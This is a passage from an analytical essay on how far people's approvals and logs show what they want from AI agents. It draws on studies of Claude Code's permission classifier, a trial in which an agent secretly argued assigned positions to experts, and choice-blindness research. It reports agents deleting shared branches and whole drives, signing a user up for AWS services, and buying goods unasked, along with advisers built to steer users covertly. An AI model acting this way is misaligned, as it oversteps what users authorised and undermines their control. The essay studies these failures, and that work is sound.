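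One reply to Schrage is that people sometimes want their earlier decisions to bind them, so holding them to those decisions can be a way of respecting them. On Sunday, the pub-goer could tell the agent never to book a table on a weekday, even if she asks. The rule would be pointless if the agent dropped it as soon as she wanted a drink.

The reply works for rules that a person sets to restrain herself. It doesn't cover "Ana declines evening events", which the agent inferred from her file and which she never promised anyone. It also doesn't cover most of her standing instructions. For example, she wrote the rule about electricity bills to save time, so if she asks to see the next bill, the agent should show it to her.

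Even a rule meant to be binding needs a way out, or the pub-goer could never undo what they decided on Sunday. One compromise is a waiting period, which would let them cancel the rule at any time but delay the change until the next day. Schrage proposes an *Agent Charter*, which would set out whose interests within a person the agent may represent, what it may decide alone and what it must refer back. He would combine it with *Reflective Escrow*, which holds a proposed decision and its reasoning for review before the agent acts. A charter could also mark which rules Ana may override on the spot and which should hold until morning, because her agent can't tell this from the rules' wording alone.

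## Experiments on what a person's approval is worth as a yardstick

Counting every mismatch as the delegate's error makes sense only if the person's answers are right. In a trial Anthropic published in August 2026, people and software disagreed on three quarters of the items, and in nearly all of those cases the person had approved something dangerous.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

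Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial that compared people with the classifier that answers permission prompts in Claude Code's auto mode. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to answer the agent's permission prompts in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

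The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and the automated check blocked 937 (89 percent). Both blocked 137 of the commands, only the check blocked 800, only the testers blocked 6, and neither blocked the remaining 110.

| | Check blocks | Check allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocks | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

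They agreed on 137 + 110 = 247 commands, or 23.5 percent. Given how often each side blocked, chance would produce nearly as much agreement:

*p*ₑ = 0.136 × 0.890 + 0.864 × 0.110 ≈ 0.216

κ = (0.235 − 0.216) / (1 − 0.216) ≈ 0.02

The check is a very poor stand-in for the testers. Approving every command would have matched their decisions far more often, in 910 of 1,053 cases (86.4 percent). Kappa barely separates the two, at 0 for approving everything and 0.02 for the check, and it doesn't measure which commands were dangerous.

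The researchers in this trial had picked commands that nobody should approve, so they knew the right answer without relying on either the people or the check. The low agreement was mostly due to human errors, as the check was right in 800 of the 806 disagreements. If Ana and her agent disagreed about 806 invoices, the company couldn't tell which of them was right until somebody looked at the delivery notes and bank accounts.

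Using the testers alongside the check wouldn't have helped much either. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, which would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The testers also seem to have become less careful as they saw more prompts. They blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed flat. A delegate that matched the testers throughout would have had to become less careful too. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

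The testers had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own code. Someone who knows that an environment was built for a study may reasonably assume that nothing in it can break. The trial also used only one kind of item, which is very different from an invoice or a draft plan. Its published figures cover only dangerous commands, so a useless check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it reported the results in an article announcing that the product would become the default for most users.

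*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports a better result from a browser game in which players made 409,000 approve-or-deny decisions and missed about one threat in three. But about 34 percent of the commands were threats, and the players were timed and knew they were being tested, so they had more reason to be suspicious than a developer at work.

Whatever the true rate is for working developers, the check didn't reach 89 percent by predicting their decisions, since it would give the same verdict on a command whoever was at the keyboard. The trial is good evidence that a person's approval can be a very weak sign that an action is safe, but none of the 1,053 commands tested whether a delegate can know what people want better than they do.

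### An agent whose opinion came from a coin flip

If a company responds by having people slow down and think, they may still give an answer that came from the agent, even after an hour. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) begins from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In the paper behind it, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in October 2026 with 50 analysts who knew causal inference, the statistics of working out what causes what.

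Each analyst used Claude Code to study data about a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or stop it, and would extend it if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent. The analysts had to make four choices along the way:

- whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost;
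- whether to compare changes over time or adjust for differences between farms;
- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on all members;
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more.

Both options were defensible each time, but the choice between them could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

For each of these choices, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option. It wasn't allowed to invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips or the instructions.

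Participants sided with the agent 86 percent of the time across four analytical choices. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report with a sensational tone but detailed figures, gives the rate as 92 percent for the productivity measure, 90 percent for the weighting, 82 percent for the method and 81 percent for the choice of farms.

A coin flip decided which side the agent took, so without any influence from the agent, agreement would have been about 50 percent. It was 86 percent. If the agent had picked its own side, the analysts might have followed it, it might have worked out their preference from the conversation, or both might have recognised the more sensible option. The coin flip rules out the last two explanations because it has no connection with what an analyst thinks or what the data show.

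It is also possible to work out roughly how many choices the agent settled. Let *f* be the share of choices in which the analyst would take whichever side the agent took, and assume that nobody deliberately does the opposite. In the remaining choices the analyst's mind is made up, and the coin matches it half the time. So

agreement = *f* + (1 − *f*)/2

0.86 = *f* + (1 − *f*)/2

*f* = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72

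This matches the effect of 72 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 60 to 83) that Herdağdelen and colleagues report. In nearly three quarters of the choices, the analyst would apparently have chosen differently if the coin had landed the other way. People in this trial mostly followed the agent, rather than the agent following them, and an agreement rate can't distinguish between the two.

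The random lean was necessary because agents have leanings of their own. An agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91 percent of test runs, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. If every analyst had worked with that agent, most would probably have produced the same analysis, and a reader could easily have mistaken this for a consensus among 50 experts.

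Ana's company could adapt the method by using the agent's real answers instead of made-up suggestions. For each invoice in a test, the company could flip a coin to decide whether she sees the agent's answer before giving her own. Suppose she agrees with the agent on 80 percent of the invoices when its answer is hidden and 95 percent when she can see it. The 15-point difference would come from the agent's influence on her, and only the 80 percent would be evidence of how well the agent predicts her judgement.

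Many of the analysts probably had no view for the agent to change. KIberblick reports that the agent took a side before the analyst did in 77 percent of the choices, and that in 39 percent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In 38 cases an analyst had already stated a preference, but still switched 60 percent of the time if the agent then disagreed, compared with 6 percent if it agreed. One analyst spent over 40 minutes reading the material and writing a detailed plan, then dropped two of its main choices when the agent argued against them.

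The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54 percent of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36 percent when the agent favoured stopping. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points, which isn't significant at the usual 5 percent level (*p* = 0.069). If the agent's lean had no effect, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 7 percent of the time. There was also no significant effect on whether analysts recommended a policy that conflicted with their own estimate.

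The agent may have influenced the recommendation mostly through the earlier steps. The four analytical leans alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or stop the service, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it fits benjosaur's worry about software that sorts the public's responses into themes before anyone chooses a policy.

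The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the safeguard against changing the plan after seeing results. It's hard to see how that could produce a gap of 72 points, though it would matter more for a borderline result. A larger limitation is that the agent had instructions to argue for one side, and an ordinary agent may argue less forcefully. The trial also used a single task with made-up data, in a field that was new to the analysts, nearly a third of whom had at most two years' experience in analysis. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI didn't reliably change the agent's influence, but 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

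Another 11 analysts worked without AI, and 6 of them made serious errors in method or code, compared with 3 of the 50 who used the agent. They also took longer, a median of 90 minutes compared with 65. These 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, a company that wants Ana's independent judgement as a yardstick may have to accept more mistakes than she would make with help.

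### The reasons people gave afterwards

After the task, the researchers asked the analysts to explain each choice without looking back at their conversation with the agent. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. In their explanations, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident as the rest (71 out of 100, compared with 73).

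The analysts may not have been deceiving themselves. Someone who accepts a good argument will naturally repeat it, and people who learned a method from a textbook don't usually cite the textbook when they explain why they used it. The analysts were also asked why an option was better, not who had suggested it. Both options were defensible, so they did nothing wrong by being persuaded.

A reader of their answers would still have had little chance of telling which choices the coin had decided. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reasonably concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't give a full picture of its influence. If Ana types "price in line with similar jobs" after reading those words in the agent's note, her comment suggests that she thought about the invoice, and she may well have. But it doesn't show that she would have reached the same view without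 the note.

The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes the same pattern in an experiment that predates AI agents. Researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices. The asking price influenced the estate agents' valuations as strongly as the students'. The students admitted this, but the estate agents, who averaged seven to nine years in the job, largely denied it and talked about the property's features and the neighbourhood.

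### Defending an answer one never gave

The analysts were defending options they had chosen, but people will also defend a choice they didn't make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University showed this in 2005 and called it *choice blindness*. An experimenter showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In some rounds the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

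Participants noticed only about 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and about a quarter when the cases they reported later were included. The explanations people gave for the wrong face sounded much like those they gave for the right one. Some people mentioned features, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen didn't have.

A preference between two strangers' faces is weak, so in 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried the same thing with moral opinions. They gave 160 people a clipboard holding a questionnaire of 12 statements to agree or disagree with, some about issues then in the news. A hidden slip of paper reversed the meaning of two statements after the person had marked them. For example, someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. When the experimenter went through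 the answers with participants a few minutes later, 69 percent accepted at least one of the two reversals, and 53 percent argued clearly for the opposite of their original position at least once.

The Lund group has found the effect in several other settings. In 2010 it had 180 supermarket customers taste jams and smell teas, then secretly swapped the samples, and the customers noticed at most a third of the swaps. In 2013 it altered 162 Swedish voters' answers to a political survey, and the voters noticed at most 22 percent of the changes.

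Andrés Rieznik and colleagues, a separate team in Argentina, repeated the political version in 2017, both face to face and online. People again accepted altered answers, but they were much more likely to notice changes to answers they had been confident about. Even when they didn't report a change, they were less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones. Unlike in Sweden, the experiment didn't change how people intended to vote.

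Some participants may have noticed a swap and kept quiet out of politeness, or because they assumed the mistake was theirs. The lower confidence in the Argentine study fits with people half noticing. But "confirmed" appears in the log whether a person failed to notice the wrong answer or was too polite to correct it.

Even given these results, Ana would probably notice an approval in her name for a €12,000 roof if she had rejected it after a long argument with the roofers. But most of her invoices matter to her about as much as a jar of jam. She is also worse off than the Lund participants, who could have compared the answer in front of them with the real one they had given minutes earlier. When an agent approves an invoice she never saw, she has no answer of her own to remember.

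### What a later confirmation is worth

If the agent answers while Ana is on a plane and she confirms its answers when she lands, her confirmation may count as ratification in law. As evidence that the agent answered as she would have, it depends on how often she would also have confirmed a wrong answer. Let *m* be the chance that the agent's answer differs from the one she would have given on her own, and *b* the chance that she confirms such an answer anyway. If she always confirms the answers that do match, the chance of a mismatch after she has confirmed is

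*mb* / (*mb* + 1 − *m*)

Suppose the agent is wrong about her on 10 percent of a group of invoices. If she accepted mismatches as often as the 2005 participants accepted the wrong face, *b* would be about 0.74, and her confirmation would lower the chance of a mismatch only from 10 to 7.6 percent. If she caught half of the mismatches, the chance would fall to 5.3 percent. "Confirmed" would mean what people usually take it to mean only if *b* were close to zero.

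Ana's objections are much better evidence than her approval. A person who says "no, I wouldn't have paid that" has rejected an answer that was on the screen and easy to accept. So a company can learn a good deal from the answers Ana corrects, but it should be slow to count the ones she leaves uncorrected as successes.

Ana's *b* is unknown, but the company could measure it using the Lund group's method. It would take 20 invoices she decided herself a few weeks ago, reverse the answers, and mix them into the list she confirms after her flight. If she corrects 5 of the 20, *b* is roughly 75 percent, and her other confirmations are worth very little. The payment system would have to ignore the reversed answers, and it would be decent to warn her beforehand that the lists may contain some. The warning might make her more careful, which the company would presumably welcome, but it would then have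 to keep mixing in reversed answers for the measurement to stay accurate.

Asking whether she is happy with the agent gives even weaker evidence. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options, such as fitness trackers or ways to deal with criticism at work, before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers were secretly set up to steer people to a worse option, and in the financial choices these shifted preferences by up to 38 percentage points. Yet 86.8 percent of people in those choices called the basic steering adviser helpful, compared with 78.9 percent for a version that also used known persuasion techniques and 97.5 percent for a neutral adviser.

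The ratings did drop a little, so they carried some information. But if half of all advisers were of the basic steering kind and half were neutral, a "helpful" rating would lower the chance that an adviser was steering its user only from 50 percent to 0.868/(0.868 + 0.975), or about 47 percent. Unlike in the coin-flip trial, the researchers had designed one option to be the best, so these users were both satisfied and worse off.

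### Hasty and considered approval

Someone who builds delegates could argue that these experiments help their case, because a click in the middle of a busy session doesn't show what a person really thinks. Most of the 910 testers who approved a dangerous command would surely have blocked it if they had stopped to read it. So a delegate that blocks it matches their considered judgement, which is what deserves respect, rather than their hasty approval.

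There are good reasons to accept this. Ana would rather the company followed her judgement when she has the delivery note in front of her than her judgement in the five minutes before lunch. Enoch's patient who fears needles is a similar case. People also seem to think more about some kinds of request than others. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they are asked to approve but only 3 percent of permission prompts, though plans may just contain more to disagree with.

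A developer can use "what she would think on reflection" to excuse any mismatch between the agent's answer and Ana's. If the agent approves an invoice that Ana rejects, the developer can say that she was in a hurry, and if she keeps rejecting such invoices, that she still hasn't thought about it properly. The claim is useful only if someone collects her considered answers and compares them with the agent's. Anthropic's figures don't include a second, slower answer from the testers. The commands were so plainly dangerous that we can reasonably guess what the testers would have said, but most reviews are less clear-cut.

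Suppose the company picks 100 doubtful invoices on which it already has Ana's quick answers. Some weeks later, it gives her the invoices again, with all the documents and five minutes for each. She can't see the agent's answer or her own earlier one. This time she rejects 40. In her quick answers, she had rejected only 15 of those 40 and none of the other 60. The agent rejects 36 of the 40, including 14 of the 15 she had rejected quickly, and 4 of the other 60.

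| Comparison | Same answer |
|---|---|
| Agent and Ana's considered answers | 92 of 100 |
| Ana's quick answers and her considered answers | 75 of 100 |
| Agent and Ana's quick answers | 73 of 100 |

With a result like this, the reply would be right. A company that compared the agent only with Ana's everyday clicks would think it a poor substitute for her, even though the agent was closer to her considered view than those clicks were. The test takes her more than eight hours, so it can cover only a small sample. Some of the 25 changed answers would also be ordinary wavering, and to find out how many, the company would have to ask her to consider some of the invoices twice.

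An agent that answers from memory is unlikely to get such a result, however. Ana's file holds her clicks, most of them hasty, so an agent that learns from it will learn to approve what she approves in a hurry. To match her considered answers, it would need something more, such as her written rules, the reasons she gave when she thought carefully, or general knowledge of what makes an invoice suspicious. The check in Claude Code has that last kind of knowledge, which is why it could do so much better than the testers. But a delegate that relies on such knowledge moves away from Ana's judgement and towards that of a competent reviewer.

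More time doesn't guarantee that an answer is the person's own, either. The analysts in the coin-flip trial worked for about an hour, and the one with the 40-minute plan had thought harder than most people do about an approval. But they had no chance to settle on an answer before they heard the agent's, or to hear an equally good case for the other side. Ana's considered answers are therefore a useful yardstick only if she gives them before she hears the agent's.

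Considering each approval carefully also reduces output. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to hand in invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, and so completed less. The sample is small, but the trade-off is familiar. A company that asks Ana for considered answers on all 1,000 invoices will either pay for the extra time or get hasty answers on a longer form.

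Even where the agent's answer matches her considered view, that doesn't give it the authority to overrule her click, and she may have had a reason for approving quickly. The agent can let her settle the disagreement by holding the payment and telling her that the supplier's bank account has changed since last month. Whatever she decides after checking the account is a better record of her judgement than either her first click or the agent's answer.

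## Records from agents in use

Hardly anyone collects people's considered answers outside experiments, but software companies have logs of the answers people give while they work, often millions of them. Some of the most detailed published figures come from Claude Code.

### What a 97 percent approval rate can mean

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic was reporting 97 percent, the same as Ana's approval rate for invoices.

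Perhaps nearly all the commands are fine, or perhaps people have stopped reading them. The approval rate fits both explanations. Here is how 1,000 prompts might turn out in each case, if nobody rejects a command that they would approve on a careful reading:

| | Commands the user would reject on a careful reading | Rejected | Approved anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all commands are fine | 30 | 30 | 0 |
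| People have stopped reading | 200 | 30 | 170 |

Anthropic thinks an approval rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex, and its trial with 1,053 testers supports this. But if almost everything Claude does is harmless, a developer who read every prompt would also approve almost everything. When Anthropic ran its automated check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the check blocked only 0.4 percent of the harmless ones.

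To tell the explanations apart, Anthropic could pick 200 approved commands at random and show them again to the users who approved them, with time to read and a plain description of what each command does. Users should stand by almost all of their approvals if nearly all commands are fine, but take back about 35 of the 200 (170/970) if they have stopped reading. Ordinary wavering would account for some reversals, but probably fewer than 35.

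The same users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans, so they are clearly able to say no. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, suggests one reason for the difference. On average, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Permission prompts are usually about how to do it. Someone who has left that to Claude may approve a command without reading it, because they have no opinion about it and just want Claude to continue. An agent that learned to predict those clicks would not be predicting the person's own judgement of the commands, because the person had left that judgement to Claude.

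Approvals rose from 93 to 97 percent, so rejections fell by more than half. The cause is also unclear. People may be reading less, or Claude may be proposing better commands. Auto mode came out between the two measurements, so the people who still answered prompts in August may have been a different group.

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written a rule that approves certain commands in advance. These rules are standing instructions, but many are so broad that they allow almost anything, such as a rule that approves any Python program. It is as if Ana had told her agent to approve every invoice that arrives as a PDF. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules and keeps the narrow ones. Most users would probably want this, but it overrides something they authorised.

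### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared sessions in which people approved Claude's actions with sessions in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session on how much harm Claude had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a live business database counted as 7 out of 10 for harm. Harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions.

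The gap fits the results with the testers, but these users were not randomly assigned to a mode. At the time, people had to choose to turn on auto mode, and those who did may have been doing safer work or taking more care to keep Claude away from live databases.

The percentages are also hard to compare because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto mode ones. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if, for example, the safety systems flagged a session even when the check had blocked the attempt. Anthropic published only the shares, not the number of sessions.

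The grading adds further doubt. If the model made the same mistakes equally often in both groups, they would make a difference between the groups harder to see but wouldn't create one. If the mistakes differ between the groups, the comparison is unreliable. For example, people in auto mode may write fuller instructions at the start because they don't expect to be asked later, and the model may then count more of the damage as requested.

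Anthropic warns about this sort of judgement in *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which concerns a different tool that also has Claude read and label conversations. If researchers require Claude to judge every conversation, it will do so even when it has almost no evidence. In Anthropic's example, Claude decides that a user dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. An agent's memory could acquire a false preference in the same way.

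Assigning each new account a default mode at random would allow a much better comparison. Anthropic could then count serious harm across all sessions, with graders who didn't know each session's mode.

### Mistaking an earlier approval for consent

The automated check also has to determine what the user has agreed to. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user told Claude to "cancel my job". Claude searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been somebody else's. Another user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a code project. Claude deleted branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Both users had given instructions, but Claude filled in the details itself. Under auto mode's rule, anything the agent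 chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

Anthropic tested the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. It let through 9 of them, or 17 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 8 to 30 percent). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Sometimes it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as consent.

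An agent answering from memory can rely on a genuine approval that covers less than it needs, such as using Ana's approval of a €900 invoice to let through one for €9,000. Anthropic has tried rewording the check's instructions but hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully.

These 52 actions are better evidence about people's wishes than most usage data, because in each case an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. But the set leaves out any action that an employee approved by mistake if nobody noticed.

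### How approval changes with experience

People can also object without being asked, by interrupting the agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, looked at how this changes as users gain experience. According to a summary of the study, *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 or more did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 percent of turns (the work Claude does after one message from the user), compared with 5 percent for people who had used Claude Code about ten times.

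Experienced users seem to stop checking each step and instead watch for trouble, which resembles Pettit's virtual control. Growing trust may not explain all of this change. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* points out that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some people may just have eventually changed a setting they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it.

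Like Ana's corrections, an interruption is much better evidence of what someone wants than the absence of one. A user who doesn't interrupt may be happy with what Claude is doing or may not be watching. In the 400,000-session analysis, each user message set off about 10 actions on average. At that rate, interrupting 9 turns in 100 is about 9 objections per 1,000 actions, whereas people who answer prompts reject about 30 per 1,000.

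Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification about twice as often as people interrupt it, according to the blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode*. These stops are abstentions, and counting them doesn't show whether they were worth the interruption. It would help to record what Claude would have done without asking, because if users nearly always choose that option, most of the questions waste their time.

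### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe either demonstrated attacks or weaknesses not yet shown to cause damage. Some agents wiped whole drives. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code.

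User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. A few reports fall into both groups. One such prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which runs whatever code is in that file, though it looks like a routine installation command. Rereading the prompt wouldn't show the user what that code does, so telling people to read more carefully won't always help.

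The 105 reports don't show how often review fails, because nobody knows how many harmful actions users stopped. They also don't show that review is useless, since in most of them the user had switched review off. People post a public report only when they notice something and mind enough to write about it, so the collection wouldn't include an agent that reorganised someone's folders in a way they slightly disliked.

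Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes so the user can see which files were changed, added or deleted before accepting or discarding the result. It asks for approval beforehand only for actions that can't be undone, such as reading a private key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99 percent of the time) and interrupted the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the changes in the other 3 were still waiting for the user's decision.

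Approving a list of effects is better evidence of what a person wants than approving a command they can't interpret. But they still have to read the list, and Ana's "confirm all" after her flight shows that people may not.

### Handing over work and handing over decisions

Coding is an unusual job, partly because developers can often undo mistakes. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work. It uses 249,834 conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, which Claude sorted by what was at stake. A third of the conversations contained no task to assess. Of the rest, 56 percent, or about 37 percent of all the conversations, involved work that affected other people, was hard to undo or could do serious damage if it went wrong. Legal and financial questions had the highest stakes.

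The study covers chats and leaves out Claude Code and Anthropic's other agents, so it is not good evidence that people now let AI make important decisions for them. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a contract can still read the draft and reject it. In 72 percent of conversations, the person led and Claude assisted. The share of conversations in which people used Claude's output unchanged fell from 21 percent for the most trivial tasks to 13 percent for the most serious. People therefore seem to pay more attention when more is at stake, at least when they are reading a draft rather than answering one of many permission prompts.

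People reworked Claude's output in 60 percent of conversations about consequential tasks, but in only 52 percent of those in the highest-stakes category, where they more often just asked for explanations. Shao and colleagues think human oversight may be weakening where it matters most. But people who ask what a clause means may be checking it before they rely on it.

All of these figures depend on Claude's labels. To check them, Shao and colleagues labelled ten public conversations themselves for each question Claude had to answer, and compared the results. Claude's labels matched theirs 56 percent of the time at first, and they reworded the questions until the labels matched every time. This is a weak test because they tuned the questions on the same conversations. Even if Claude labelled ten new conversations without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as 26 percent. Anthropic's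 *Enabling independent research* (2026) explains that labelling errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

What people say they want differs somewhat from what Claude Code users do. In a survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), many respondents wanted AI to do much of a task but leave important decisions or the final approval to them. They were more relaxed about routine jobs, and 76.8 percent of responses about scheduling appointments described an AI that would simply do it. The Claude Code users, who were a different group of people, had the final approval and almost always gave it. Still, someone can sensibly want the right to refuse while expecting to use it rarely, as long as they notice when they should refuse.

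### An agent that signed its user up

Smith (2026), in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*, reports that Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an AI agent to fix a problem on his machine. The agent fixed it but also signed him up, without being asked, for services from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Posta wasn't sure what else it had touched.

Posta's request authorized the agent to repair his machine. That presumably included changing some settings, but it doesn't seem to have included signing up for outside services. Whether he would have to pay for those services is a separate question, as it was with the drone company's invoice.

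It is less clear what he would have said if the agent had asked. He never requested the services, but people often agree to things they didn't request. He might have reluctantly agreed if the repair had depended on one of them, and the agent could have found out by asking him one question.

The repair worked, so a log of completed tasks would record the episode as a success. But the sign-up was right only if the repair needed it and it was worth the cost. Posta also couldn't properly approve all the agent's actions after the fact, because he didn't know what they all were.

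*ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that Annika Benning asked her agent to help her choose a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent ordered one, paid for it with the refund and skipped the usual confirmation step. Even if it picked the swimsuit she would have chosen, she hadn't asked it to buy one.

### Items the person never saw

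We know about these two cases because the users noticed. Usually a log records only that the agent acted and nobody complained. To measure how often Claude Code sessions succeed, Anthropic had a model read the transcripts and look for signs such as passing tests, because it couldn't ask people whether they had got what they wanted. Passing tests are evidence that the code works, but the user might still have wanted it written differently.

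Suppose Ana's agent settles 900 invoices alone and refers the 100 it is least sure about to her, and she disagrees with its provisional answer on 20 of them. The company can't assume that she would also disagree on a fifth of the other 900, because the agent was surer about those. It can't assume that she would agree on all of them either, because she hasn't seen them. Based on this log alone, the number of invoices on which she would disagree could be anywhere from 20 to 920 out of 1,000. Collecting more logs of this kind wouldn't help, because the range would be just as wide in proportion with a million invoices.

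The company can narrow it by having the agent hold back 100 of the 900 at random and ask Ana about them without showing its own answers. If she disagrees on 3, the best estimate is that she would disagree on 27 of all 900, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 6 to 77. The makers of widely used agents could do the same with one action in a thousand, which most users would hardly notice. But the question would have to look different from an ordinary permission prompt, or many users might approve it without reading it.
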